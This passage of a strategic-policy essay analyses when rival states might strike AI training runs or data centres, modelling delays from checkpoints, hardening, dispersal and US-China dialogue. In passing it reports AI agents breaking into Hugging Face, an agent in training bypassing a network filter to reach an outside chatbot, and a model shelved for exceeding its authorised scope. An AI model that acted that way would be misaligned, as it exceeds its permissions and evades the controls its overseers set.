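The second stage is also easier to spread over several sites. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, and the machines doing this don't need constant contact with each other. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-2 this way on computers in many places. The model was far smaller than a frontier model, so it is only modest evidence that a leading developer could do the same.

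Developers save checkpoints often, whether or not they fear an attack, because parts of a large cluster keep failing. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours, according to its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, and a full checkpoint might take up 14 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send that checkpoint to another city in a little over three hours.

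The owner can copy the model before the run ends. On day 80 of a 90-day run, a checkpoint in another city preserves nearly all the work the chips have done, and it may already be a powerful model.

### How much delay a strike would buy

Suppose that an attack leaves a checkpoint intact and a share s of the run's compute still working. If the run had L days left, the remaining work will now take L/s days, so the delay is

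L × (1/s − 1)

If a strike leaves a 90-day training run with a fifth of its computing capacity, each remaining day of work takes five days, which adds four days of delay. A strike on day 10, with 80 days of work left, therefore delays the model by 320 days, while a strike on day 80 delays it by only 40.

If the attacker also destroys the checkpoints, the owner has to restart the run, which then finishes 90/0.2 = 450 days after the attack.

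| Day of the strike | Delay if a current checkpoint survives | Delay if all checkpoints are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 days | 370 days |
| 45 | 180 days | 405 days |
| 80 | 40 days | 440 days |
| 89 | 4 days | 449 days |

Destroying the checkpoints on day 10 of the run adds only 50 days of delay, but destroying them on day 80 adds 400. If the newest surviving copy is a week old, the owner has to repeat a week's work, which adds 35 days.

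A last-minute attack therefore achieves little unless the attacker can also destroy every recent copy. Bombs are poorly suited to this because the copies are small and could be anywhere. A hacker or a dishonest employee might do better, especially if the developer kept very few copies for fear of theft. The developer could reduce the risk of both theft and loss by storing an encrypted copy in another city and keeping the key somewhere else.

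The formula holds only if the surviving chips work as efficiently as before and the owner never replaces the others. The second condition is hard to believe over a delay of 320 days. If the owner can replace all the lost chips R days after the attack, the delay cannot exceed R × (1 − s). With replacements after 100 days and a fifth of the compute left, the limit is 80 days, so the strike on day 10 delays the run by 80 days instead of 320. The strike on day 80 still delays it by 40 days.

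The owner may also have chips doing other work. If a company used a third of its chips for the run and lost that third, it could move half of the rest from serving customers to training and continue at full speed. The replacement chips would need fast enough connections, and the company would lose a lot of business, but a government that thought the run was decisive would probably insist on the move.

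### Striking before the evidence is in

An attacker learns more about a training run as it goes on. The attacker can monitor the site's electricity use, and its spies may hear how well early checkpoints did in tests. But if checkpoints would survive an attack, the benefit of attacking shrinks over the same period.

Suppose the attacker thinks a 90-day run has a 30% chance of being decisive, and will know for certain by day 80. It gains 1 for each day it delays a decisive run and nothing for delaying any other run. It loses 50 by striking, whether or not the run is decisive, and a strike leaves a fifth of the compute intact.

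| | Value of striking on day 10 | Value of waiting until day 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint survives | 0.3 × 320 − 50 = 46 | 0, because a strike would gain 40 and cost 50 |
| All checkpoints are lost | 0.3 × 370 − 50 = 61 | 0.3 × (440 − 50) = 117 |
| A checkpoint survives, and the owner replaces its chips in 100 days | 0.3 × 80 − 50 = −26 | 0 |

If the attacker can destroy the checkpoints, it does best to wait for proof and strike at the end, as the argument for danger implies. If it can't, a late strike isn't worthwhile, and the attacker may strike in the second week instead, when there is a 70% chance that the run is harmless.

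Off-site checkpoints therefore protect the end of a run much better than the beginning. The beginning is safer if the owner can find replacement chips quickly, perhaps through an agreement to borrow another company's cluster. An attacker that expected heavy retaliation would not strike at either time. If the penalty from retaliation were 100, for example, the attacker would have a net loss of 4 even from an early strike if a checkpoint survived.

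The example treats every day of delay as equally valuable, but in a close race a short delay could decide the result. If the attacker's own project is 30 days behind, a 40-day delay puts it in front, while a rival two years behind gains little from the same delay. The last weeks are therefore most dangerous when the two sides are nearly level and each thinks finishing first will be decisive.

### Nobody may know the end date

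Training schedules can slip by weeks, as OpenAI's did in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

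Another interruption came within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date.

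Nobody has shown that any of these runs was decisive. But a rival planning to strike just before one ended would have been wrong about the end date by weeks, and in mid-August it might have attacked a run that had not started. The developer did not know the end date either, because it had not foreseen the incidents that caused the pauses.

A pause can also mislead a rival that relies on watching from outside. A site's electricity use may fall because the run has finished, because the company has stopped it for safety reasons, or because of a technical failure. If the chips move straight to other work, electricity use may not fall at all.

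Uncertainty about when a run will end makes a last-minute strike harder to carry out, but it doesn't necessarily make a strike less likely. Suppose the attacker thinks the run is equally likely to end on any day between day 60 and day 120. If it waits until day 80, there is a one-in-three chance that the run has already finished. To be sure of striking in time, it would have to move before day 60. An attacker could also think it has more time than it does, as US analysts did before China's first nuclear test in 1964. A government that knows its estimate could be wrong in either direction may feel under pressure for months instead of weeks.

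### Recognising a decisive run

Knowing when a run will end is of little use if the attacker can't tell whether it matters. Brundage thinks that states can make informed estimates of how much compute their rivals have, because the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large clusters need conspicuous buildings and power. But he gives three reasons why even a perfect count would not be enough:

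- One country may control chips that are in a data centre in another.
- The same chips can do many kinds of work, and it is hard to verify which.
- Better algorithms can get more out of the same chips.

The last of these is probably the most troublesome for an attacker. A run on the world's largest cluster might only slightly improve an existing product, while a smaller run with a new method might produce something far more important.

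Insiders may not know whether the run will be decisive either. Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a bigger model will predict text, but they can't forecast nearly as well whether it will be able to do a particular job, such as running a research programme. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Even a spy with full access might therefore learn only what the engineers expect, which could be mistaken.

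Even so, a government might act on very little evidence. Brundage warns that a state could feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believed a rival was close to an AI system that could neutralise its nuclear weapons. He thinks the danger is greater than in the Cold War because AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. The superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces.

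### Why the window may stay open after the run

The owner of a finished model still needs chips to run it, and large-scale work takes many copies. Suppose the owner has enough chips for 100,000 copies and loses 80% of those chips in an attack. The model survives, but the owner can run only 20,000 copies, and work that would have taken one year takes five.

A state that stole the model would still need computing power to use it. Brundage cites RAND researchers who found that leading companies were years away from keeping out sophisticated state hackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the leader by default, limited mainly by the computing power they have to adapt and run AI systems. If he is right, much of the advantage after a decisive run would still depend on data centres that an enemy can attack.

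That gives a rival a reason to wait. It can let the run finish, find out what the model can do, and attack the data centres only if the result is as bad as it feared. The attack would achieve less than an early strike, but the attacker would be much less likely to start a war over a model that proved less capable than feared. A developer can also finish a model and decide not to use it widely. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

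Three developments could remove the option of waiting. The first is rapid self-improvement. If every month the model found ways to double what its owner could do with each chip, the owner could lose 80% of its chips and regain its earlier capacity in about ten weeks. A rival that expected this would see the end of the run as a real deadline.

Immediate military use could also close the window. If the model could quickly improve air defences or disable a rival's forces, a strike that the rival could have carried out on the last day of training might be impossible a month later. In the same collection as Brundage, Fearon doubts that even AGI would allow a reliable disarming attack on a well-prepared nuclear state. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep important systems off networks.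 A nuclear-armed rival that accepted this would have less to fear from the model and less reason to attack before it was finished.

The owner could also send copies abroad and run them in data centres in several countries. An attacker would then have to strike states it had no quarrel with, which might bring them into the war. The copies would be of limited use without enough chips in those countries, and each one would increase the risk of theft. The owner would probably have to arrange all this well before the run ended.

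The last weeks of training are as dangerous as the original argument suggests if a rival expects one of these things to happen within days. If the rival expects slower AI progress after the run and doubts that any of them will happen soon, the end of training is one step in a longer process.

### Is a long uncertain period worse than a fast race?

In her essay in the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". Everyone knows that something important may be coming, but nobody can tell how close the others are or what they would do with it. States then assume the worst, build up their own capabilities and alarm each other further. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went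 through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps thinks AI is harder to judge than nuclear forces because it has no equivalent of a missile count. Companies also lead the work, and one could raise tensions by following a commercial schedule that its government did not choose. She concludes that faster progress could make the world safer if other states could see it happening, because it would shorten the time they spend guessing. She also hopes AGI would help by simulating how a crisis might develop and showing leaders how an enemy was likely to interpret their actions.

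Brundage takes nearly the opposite view in his own essay. He thinks fierce competition makes companies cut corners on safety and leaves governments too little time to prepare for crises. As an example, he says companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months two years earlier, but by the time he wrote, outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks. Shorter testing would also give a rival less time between the end of a run and the use of the model to learn what it was facing and negotiate.

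Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they assume different timescales. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so progress could speed up a good deal and still leave a decade to prepare. Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, there will be no long period of uncertainty to worry about.

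Some invented numbers help show what else they disagree about. Suppose the chance of war is 0.5% in each year of the uncertain period. The total risk is about 9.5% over 20 years and about 2.5% over five, so faster progress that shortened the period from 20 years to five would avoid about seven percentage points of risk. But if faster progress also made the final shift in power more abrupt, raising the risk of war in the last months by more than about seven points, the slower path would be safer.

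Kreps's argument also depends on what the rivals see once the uncertainty clears. If they see they are roughly level, both can relax, but if one sees that the other will be far ahead in three weeks, better information could cause the attack Kreps wants to prevent. Her Cold War comparison has the same difficulty. The superpowers learned more about each other after 1962, but the Soviet Union also built enough survivable missiles to make a first strike hopeless, and that may have calmed both sides more than the information did.

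She also recognises that a state that is open about its progress may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival keeps quiet. She suggests increasing openness in small steps that each side can check. Outsiders could track compute and electricity use, for instance, without seeing a model's design. This seems useful early in a race, when the main danger is exaggerated fear, but less so in the last weeks, when the fear might be justified.

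### Whether leaders would believe it

In their October 2026 paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung predict that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find this only partly comforting, because the disbelief that makes a preventive war less likely also makes leaders less likely to prevent an accident in which people lose control of AI.

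Leaders who had ignored the warnings might change their minds if a rival's best systems were visibly improving themselves. But the signs would probably appear only once a powerful model was already doing AI research, too late to stop the run that produced it. Those leaders might take the next run much more seriously, so the most dangerous weeks could come before a second or third decisive run, if the first had persuaded them but had not yet settled the competition.

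Disbelief may also be fading. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, shared it and called for a ban on artificial superintelligence. President Trump was much less worried, calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching.

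The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. This makes official beliefs harder to judge, because a rival could no longer tell from the term alone whether an American official meant an ordinary chatbot or a system that might change the balance of power.

Leaders might also attack because they misjudge a rival's training run. The triple-risk paper finds little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and argues that people in the American technology industry have done much to promote the idea of a race. An American government that believed in this race could mistake a routine Chinese run for a decisive one. If the United States treated China as though it were already racing, China might start to race in response.

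### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about some of these dangers. Their negotiators had already discussed AI during economic talks that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but calls the technology AI. The two governments planned another exchange by the end of November.

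The channel was still being set up in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrases Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on the 10th that the countries "are establishing" it. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release.

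Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The presidents were due to meet in Miami in December.

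The channel could be valuable if an AI system did something its owner had not intended. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers during a test, a quick message might persuade China that this was not the start of an attack. That would matter most during a tense training run, when China might already be looking for signs of hostility. But the September commitments don't define "incident", so each government can decide when it has to call.

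To reduce the fear of a training run that is going as planned, its owner would have to say something believable about what the model will be able to do and how the owner will use it. A warning about accidents does not reduce that fear.

Brundage suggests that states could notify each other before major releases or large jumps in capability, and allow visits to each other's research facilities. Advance notice would calm a rival if the news was modest. But if the owner announced that a decisive run would end on 14 March, it would give its rival a date the rival had been unable to find out. Notice would be safer if the owner also made the date less important, for example by promising to wait several months after training before any large-scale use and to let foreign observers attend the tests. The rival would then have time to negotiate after the run, although it would still have to trust that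 the owner was not using the model in secret.

The presidents may also have set a first limit on the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both sides kept to this, neither could hand its forces over to a new model on the day it was finished, but a person could still approve an attack that the model had planned. VOA points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, so it would be hard to hold either side to it.

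Other American policies give China more reason to worry about an American training run. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. With fewer chips to rent abroad, China will find it harder to catch up after an American breakthrough, so it has more to lose when an American run finishes. The restrictions would also limit what China could do with a stolen model, which makes theft a poorer substitute for an attack. In the interview about military AI, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

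## The years spent building hardened or dispersed compute

A training run takes months, but protecting the data centres it needs would take years. The kind of protection affects how many years it would take and when a rival would see that it was losing its chance to strike.

### Burying data centres

Estimates of the time and cost of building data centres underground vary widely. According to Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, puts the cost at more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice that of building above ground. He expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues expect much higher figures, with construction taking three to five times the normal construction time and costing several hundred billion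 dollars.

Much of the gap comes from scale. Hall was pricing concrete shelters without their power, cooling or servers. One the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million, and most of his clients want something smaller. A frontier data centre must shed about a gigawatt of heat, which is much harder from inside a mountain. Both estimates may also be biased, since Hall sells bunkers and Hendrycks and his co-authors want to discourage hardening. No company is known to have built an underground site large enough to train a leading model, so neither estimate has been tested.

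The United Arab Emirates may provide an example of such a construction period if it buries part of its planned network of data centres. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the sites as smaller and hardened, but *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that underground construction was still only being considered in September.

Two American companies hope to bury much smaller units quickly. Traysar has shown a truck-mounted drilling rig, and Armada makes modular data centres that it can deliver wherever there is electricity. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* describes their plan to link buried modules into a network for military and other critical work. Armada's largest module draws 10 megawatts, so matching the power draw of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, would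 take about 125 of them. A few modules could keep a finished model running for the armed forces, but they would be poorly suited to training the next one.

Most operators are doing much less. A security consultant told Jones that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority", and that companies have concentrated on car bombs and intruders. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for high-security standards for military and intelligence data centres, but the government had not produced them by June 2026, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

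### Air defence and spare equipment

Air defence could be in place sooner than a bunker, because a government can move a battery it already owns, so it might protect a data centre during the years of construction. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2022 that a new Patriot battery with its missiles cost about $1.1 billion. That is a modest addition to a project worth tens of billions, but batteries are scarce, and armed forces also want them for bases and cities. They also do not stop every attack, as the strikes on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf showed.

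The American Security Project, a think tank, estimates that the United States needs to spend at least $2 billion more on cyber and physical defences for AI data centres by 2030. Two Patriot batteries would cost slightly more than $2 billion, so the estimate can hardly include serious protection against missiles. The think tank also wants at least $500 billion more invested in AI compute, partly to provide spare capacity when a data centre fails.

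A fully redundant data centre is expensive because it duplicates everything, including the chips. An owner could instead stock spares of the parts that take longest to replace. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025, so having a spare could save more than two years. Spare chips are a worse investment because newer models soon outperform them.

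Fast replacement can still greatly shorten the delay from a strike. In the earlier example, where a strike leaves a fifth of the compute, replacing the rest in 30 days instead of 100 would cut the longest possible delay from 80 days to 24.

### Many sites and one training run

Spreading compute over more sites reduces the spare capacity an owner needs. An owner that wants 100 units left after losing one site needs 200 units at two sites, but only 125 at five. This saving disappears if an enemy can destroy many sites at once. To have 100 units left after losing five sites out of ten, the owner again needs 200. The planners of the MX missile shelters also had to consider an enemy that could destroy many sites at once.

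Building several sites in parallel need not take longer than building one if they can all get electricity, but in the United States many cannot. The American Security Project reports that about 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and names power as the main constraint on construction.

Dispersed sites can easily run separate copies of a finished model, but training one model together is harder. In ordinary training, each group of chips works through different examples, and all the groups then average their calculated changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, every exchange involves about 2 terabytes, so if each step takes ten seconds, two sites need a connection of about 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. A company that owns enough fibre can manage this. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest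 Gemini model across several data centres.

A newer approach is to average less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each group train alone for 500 steps before comparing results. This produced a model about as good as ordinary training does, while exchanging 500 times less data. In the trillion-weight example, average traffic would fall to 3.2 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial connection can carry. Each site could also work for about 83 minutes between exchanges, so a short break in the cable would do little harm.

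The public demonstrations are much smaller than that example. In 2024, Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips across three continents. In 2025, Google researchers tested models up to about that size and reported that infrequent averaging reduced quality less as models grew. That same year, Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run over sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expected developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first.

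Several things still limit the method. Each site needs enough chips to hold and train a full copy of the model, which rules out very small sites. Adding sites means processing more examples before each update, and beyond a certain point the extra examples do little to improve the model. Slow or broken sites hold up the others or drop out. Each site also has a copy of the model that someone could steal.

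In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect that distributed training and more efficient algorithms will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for work beyond today's frontier. If they are right, the buildout window could close without anyone building hardened facilities. A rival would find this shift harder to anticipate than the construction of a bunker, and might learn about it too late to strike.

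### An illustrative five-year schedule

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and decides to protect most of it over five years. At the end of years one through five, its protected sites hold 0, 10, 25, 50 and 80 units, with steady growth in between. A decisive training run needs 40 units. A strike destroys everything unprotected and nothing protected. All these numbers are invented.

The protected sites reach 40 units about seven months into year 4. Until then a strike can stop the run, but afterwards it can only disrupt the owner's other work. This threshold is similar to the "zone of immunity" that Barak feared Iran would enter.

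How long the rival's strike delays the run depends on what happens to the protected sites still under construction. The table assumes that the run is ready to start when the strike happens and that the owner does not rebuild its ordinary data centres.

| Time of the strike | Protected units | Delay if protected construction continues | Delay if the strike also sets construction back two years |
|---|---|---|---|
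| End of year 1 | 0 | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| End of year 2 | 10 | 1.6 years | 3.6 years |
| End of year 3 | 25 | 0.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Middle of year 4 | 37.5 | 0.1 years | 2.1 years |
| End of year 4 | 50 | None | None |

If construction continues, a strike just before the threshold achieves almost nothing, because the owner soon opens the next protected site and starts the run there. A rival that wanted a long delay would have to strike in the first two years.

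If a strike also hit the construction sites, the rival could expect a delay of at most about two years, because the owner could probably rebuild ordinary data centres in that time. The rival could get the full delay by striking at any time until seven months into year 4, but would get none by striking later. It would therefore have no reason to hurry at first and could use the time to learn more about the project. The pressure to strike would build in the last weeks before the threshold.

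Real bunkers probably fall between these two cases. Builders dig the tunnels before they install the chips, so a site may be hard to damage well before it is useful. This may already be true of Pickaxe Mountain in Iran. A rival may therefore have less time to set back construction than it would expect from the number of working chips.

### A rival that fears a later run

The end of the buildout matters only to a rival that expects a decisive run after the threshold. A rival that fears a run in year 2 can wait and strike once that run is under way, whether or not the data centres are being hardened, and one that fears no run loses nothing important when they become safe.

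Destroying the ordinary data centres in year 3 would not delay a run starting at the end of year 4, because the protected sites would have 50 units by then. A rival that feared such a run would have to attack the protection programme itself, long before it could know whether the run would be decisive. If the attack had a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 100, and the rival would lose 20 by making it, it would be worth making only if the rival put the chance of a decisive later run above 40%.

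China may not think this way. Karl Mueller, in his essay in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to make better use of the technology. They would then want to steal American research and have little reason to destroy the data centres that produce it. Michael Mazarr, another RAND strategist, similarly writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

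This reassurance depends partly on China being able to follow. If the United States made its models much harder to steal while burying its data centres, China would lose its main alternative to a strike. American security officials would reasonably want to do both.

### When the amount needed keeps changing

The schedule above assumes that a decisive run always needs 40 units. But training runs have been getting larger, and if the requirement grows during construction, the threshold will take longer to reach.

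| End of year | Protected units | Needed, if constant | Needed, if it grows by 10 a year | Needed, if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 160 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 320 |
| 5 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 640 |

If the requirement grows by 10 units a year, the protected sites catch up at the end of year 5, about 17 months later than before. If it doubles every year, they never catch up on this schedule, and by the end of year 5 the owner would need eight times as much protected compute as it had. Doubling every year is a reasonable assumption, since the largest single sites have been growing faster than that.

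If the amount of protected compute needed for the largest training runs keeps rising out of reach, the buildout is less likely to provoke a strike, because a rival that can still stop a run next year has time to wait. The buildout is also a poor investment for an owner that wants to protect those runs. However, the rival might count the new bunkers without noticing how much the requirement has grown, and attack to keep the owner from reaching a threshold it was not close to.

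Better algorithms, by contrast, shorten the window. Suppose that at the end of year 3, when the owner has 25 protected units, its researchers find a method that cuts the requirement from 40 to 20. The window closes that day, seven months early, and the rival may not know. A rival that understood this could not safely wait until the owner was just short of the threshold, because it would not know what the threshold was. It might strike earlier to be safe, or conclude that it had probably missed its chance and give up.

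### Power, water and cables

A data centre inside a mountain still needs electricity, cooling and an outside network connection. A large one can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, according to the American Security Project, which warns that a cooling failure can shut down a site and even destroy hardware. Many of the local utilities that supply data centres have few IT staff and run old control systems. American officials said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years and aimed to disrupt them if a conflict broke out over Taiwan.

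If only half of the protected capacity in the schedule has its own power and cooling, the amount that could keep working after outside supplies failed would be 0, 5, 12.5, 25 and 40 units at the end of years 1 to 5. The owner would reach the original requirement of 40 units at the end of year 5 instead of during year 4.

Losing power is less serious than losing chips, since a site can restart once repairs are finished. Repairs could be quick, or could take years if the owner has to order a new transformer. Cutting the fibre might not stop a training run at a single site, but it would cut customers off and eventually disrupt a run spread over several sites.

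These weak points make a protected site less useful to its owner, but like covert sabotage, they may also make the end of the buildout less alarming to a rival. The owner could even leave the site dependent on the public grid until the last stage of the buildout. But the site would then be exposed to ordinary blackouts and other enemies, and the owner might struggle to explain to its citizens why it had spent billions on a bunker whose power others could cut.

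### If sabotage stops working

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the triple-risk paper, worry that the AI industry could become safe from hackers before it is safe from missiles. Under MAIM, missiles are a last resort, but a government-backed project might be able to use many AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws, and AI-assisted surveillance might catch saboteurs. Deterrence would then depend entirely on missiles, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

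They describe a scenario in which one country starts hiding its most advanced work, and its rival mistakenly comes to believe that a particular data centre is training the most powerful model yet. The rival can no longer disrupt the run quietly, so it considers firing missiles at the data centre, which would risk nuclear war.

This can happen even with imperfect security, as long as one worried rival cannot get in, or can get in but cannot do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that countries with strong cyber forces have rarely carried out very damaging cyberattacks, even during wars. If they are right, deterrence by sabotage may already depend on missiles more than its supporters would like. The long Chinese presence in American networks is some evidence against their view, though access to a water company falls far short of the ability to ruin a training run.

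They do not conclude that states should give up on deterrence. They argue that a race to AGI would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and say they cannot tell which risk is greater. They would prefer international safety agreements that can be checked and enforced. Their argument is mainly a warning about the order in which a country protects itself. If the owner in the five-year schedule shut out hackers by the end of year 2, its rival could rely only on missiles for the 19 months until the threshold.

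### Whether Rideout covers the transition

Frelinger and Mueller are more hopeful about protection. If the American AI industry could survive an attack and keep working, an attacker would risk a war and gain little. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter a rival's military uses of AI, so that the country would be less afraid of coming second. Their Rideout strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down.

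This is compatible with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning, which describes a different stage. A country that can stop hackers but not missiles invites a missile attack. Once it can stop both, a rival has little to gain from either kind of attack, but the problem is how to get from the first stage to the second.

Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster "on the path toward AGI, regardless of the course it takes". The transition to resilient compute is a separate problem from the transition to AGI and has its own timeline. A country could be halfway through burying its data centres while still many years from AGI.

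In the RAND collection, Mueller gives two reasons to think the United States could get through those years safely. Its AI industry is already large and varied enough to be difficult to cripple. Its nuclear and conventional forces would also make a large attack on its territory extremely dangerous for the attacker from the first day of construction. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. On this view, the United States already has some protection during the buildout.

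The argument is weaker if an attacker wants to stop one company rather than the whole industry. A leading developer might train its best model at only a few sites, so attacking them would need far fewer weapons. Mueller accepts that retaliation is also less certain after a small or deniable attack. He notes that making an attack less likely to succeed deters an enemy only if a failed attempt would set the enemy back, so better defences may do little to discourage a hacker who can try again the next day.

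Mueller also thinks most protective measures should not alarm a rival, because they add little offensive power. But a bunker can alarm a rival without adding any, because it removes the rival's means of stopping what happens inside, and with it the bargaining power that Fearon's declining state fights to keep. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of Rideout, also raises the possibility that Beijing would see hardening as preparation for a bid for technological monopoly. Mueller recognises the general conflict, writing that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

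Rideout therefore seems to depend on existing military deterrence during the transition. That may well be enough to protect the United States from a Chinese missile attack. It would be much less reassuring for a country like the UAE, which has no nuclear weapons and has already failed to deter attacks on its data centres.

A clearer threat of retaliation could help while construction is under way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals a model's weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Officials would write a detailed plan, keep most of it secret, and publish a shorter, less precise statement. Making this commitment would be much quicker than construction, but the government would have to be willing to carry out the threat. Mueller warns that a precise red line can also show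 an opponent how far it can safely go.

### Ways to shorten or soften the transition

The cheapest first step is to protect backups and checkpoints, which helps mainly against a strike late in a run. A rival will probably not see this happen, so it would have no visible deadline for striking. The main drawback is a greater risk of theft, because every copy needs guarding. Spare transformers and agreements to share chips would also shorten recovery. They reduce the value of a strike gradually, with no date after which a strike suddenly stops working.

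Quiet commercial dispersal is slower but avoids an announced deadline. Companies already build where they can get electricity, and no legislature has to approve a programme with a completion date, as legislatures did in Russia in 1914 and the United States in 1940. A government could encourage more sites by approving power connections faster, but it would have limited control over the result. Companies choose sites mainly for cost and power, and Mueller expects them to resist changes that make their work less efficient unless they see the need. If a rival discovered that a supposedly commercial programme was a government one, it might start to suspect every new data centre.

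In March 2026 the US government selected two private developers to build very large data centres on federal land in Texas and Utah, as part of a push to use military bases, according to Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026). In May the Defense Department asked for another $30 billion for such projects. A base's guards and fences will not stop a missile, and a data centre inside a base looks more like a military target.

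Building in parallel with the rival addresses the shift in power more directly. If both countries protect their compute at the same pace, neither has to fear a long period in which only the other is safe. But they would have to stay roughly in step. If one follows the five-year schedule and the other is a year behind, the first is protected for a year while the second is still exposed. During that year, the first might be more willing to attack, because it would have less to fear from retaliation against its own data centres.

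Parallel building is also the most expensive option, since both countries pay for bunkers or duplicate sites. Once both have finished, neither can easily stop the other from training a model that might escape human control. Hendrycks and his co-authors would consider that a serious loss.

Agreed limits could preserve some of that ability. In the schedule, the two countries might agree to protect no more than 30 units each, which would keep important services and finished models running through an attack but would not support a training run that needs 40. Each side could still stop the other's most dangerous training, so neither would face a threshold. But each would have to leave its own largest runs exposed indefinitely, and a better algorithm could make 30 units enough for the training the limit was meant to prevent.

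Such a limit would be hard to verify. Vaynman and Volpe, in another essay in the RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar and so closely mixed. Inspectors would need so much access that they could learn commercial and military secrets. Counting buried buildings would be easier than inspecting models, but inspectors would also have to know how many chips each building held and whether distant sites could train a model together.

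As a simpler first step alongside dispersal, hardening and active defence, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The promise would be easy to make, but he admits that there is too little trust for it to solve the problem alone. It would be most believable when neither side could gain much by breaking it, and during the buildout at least one side still could.
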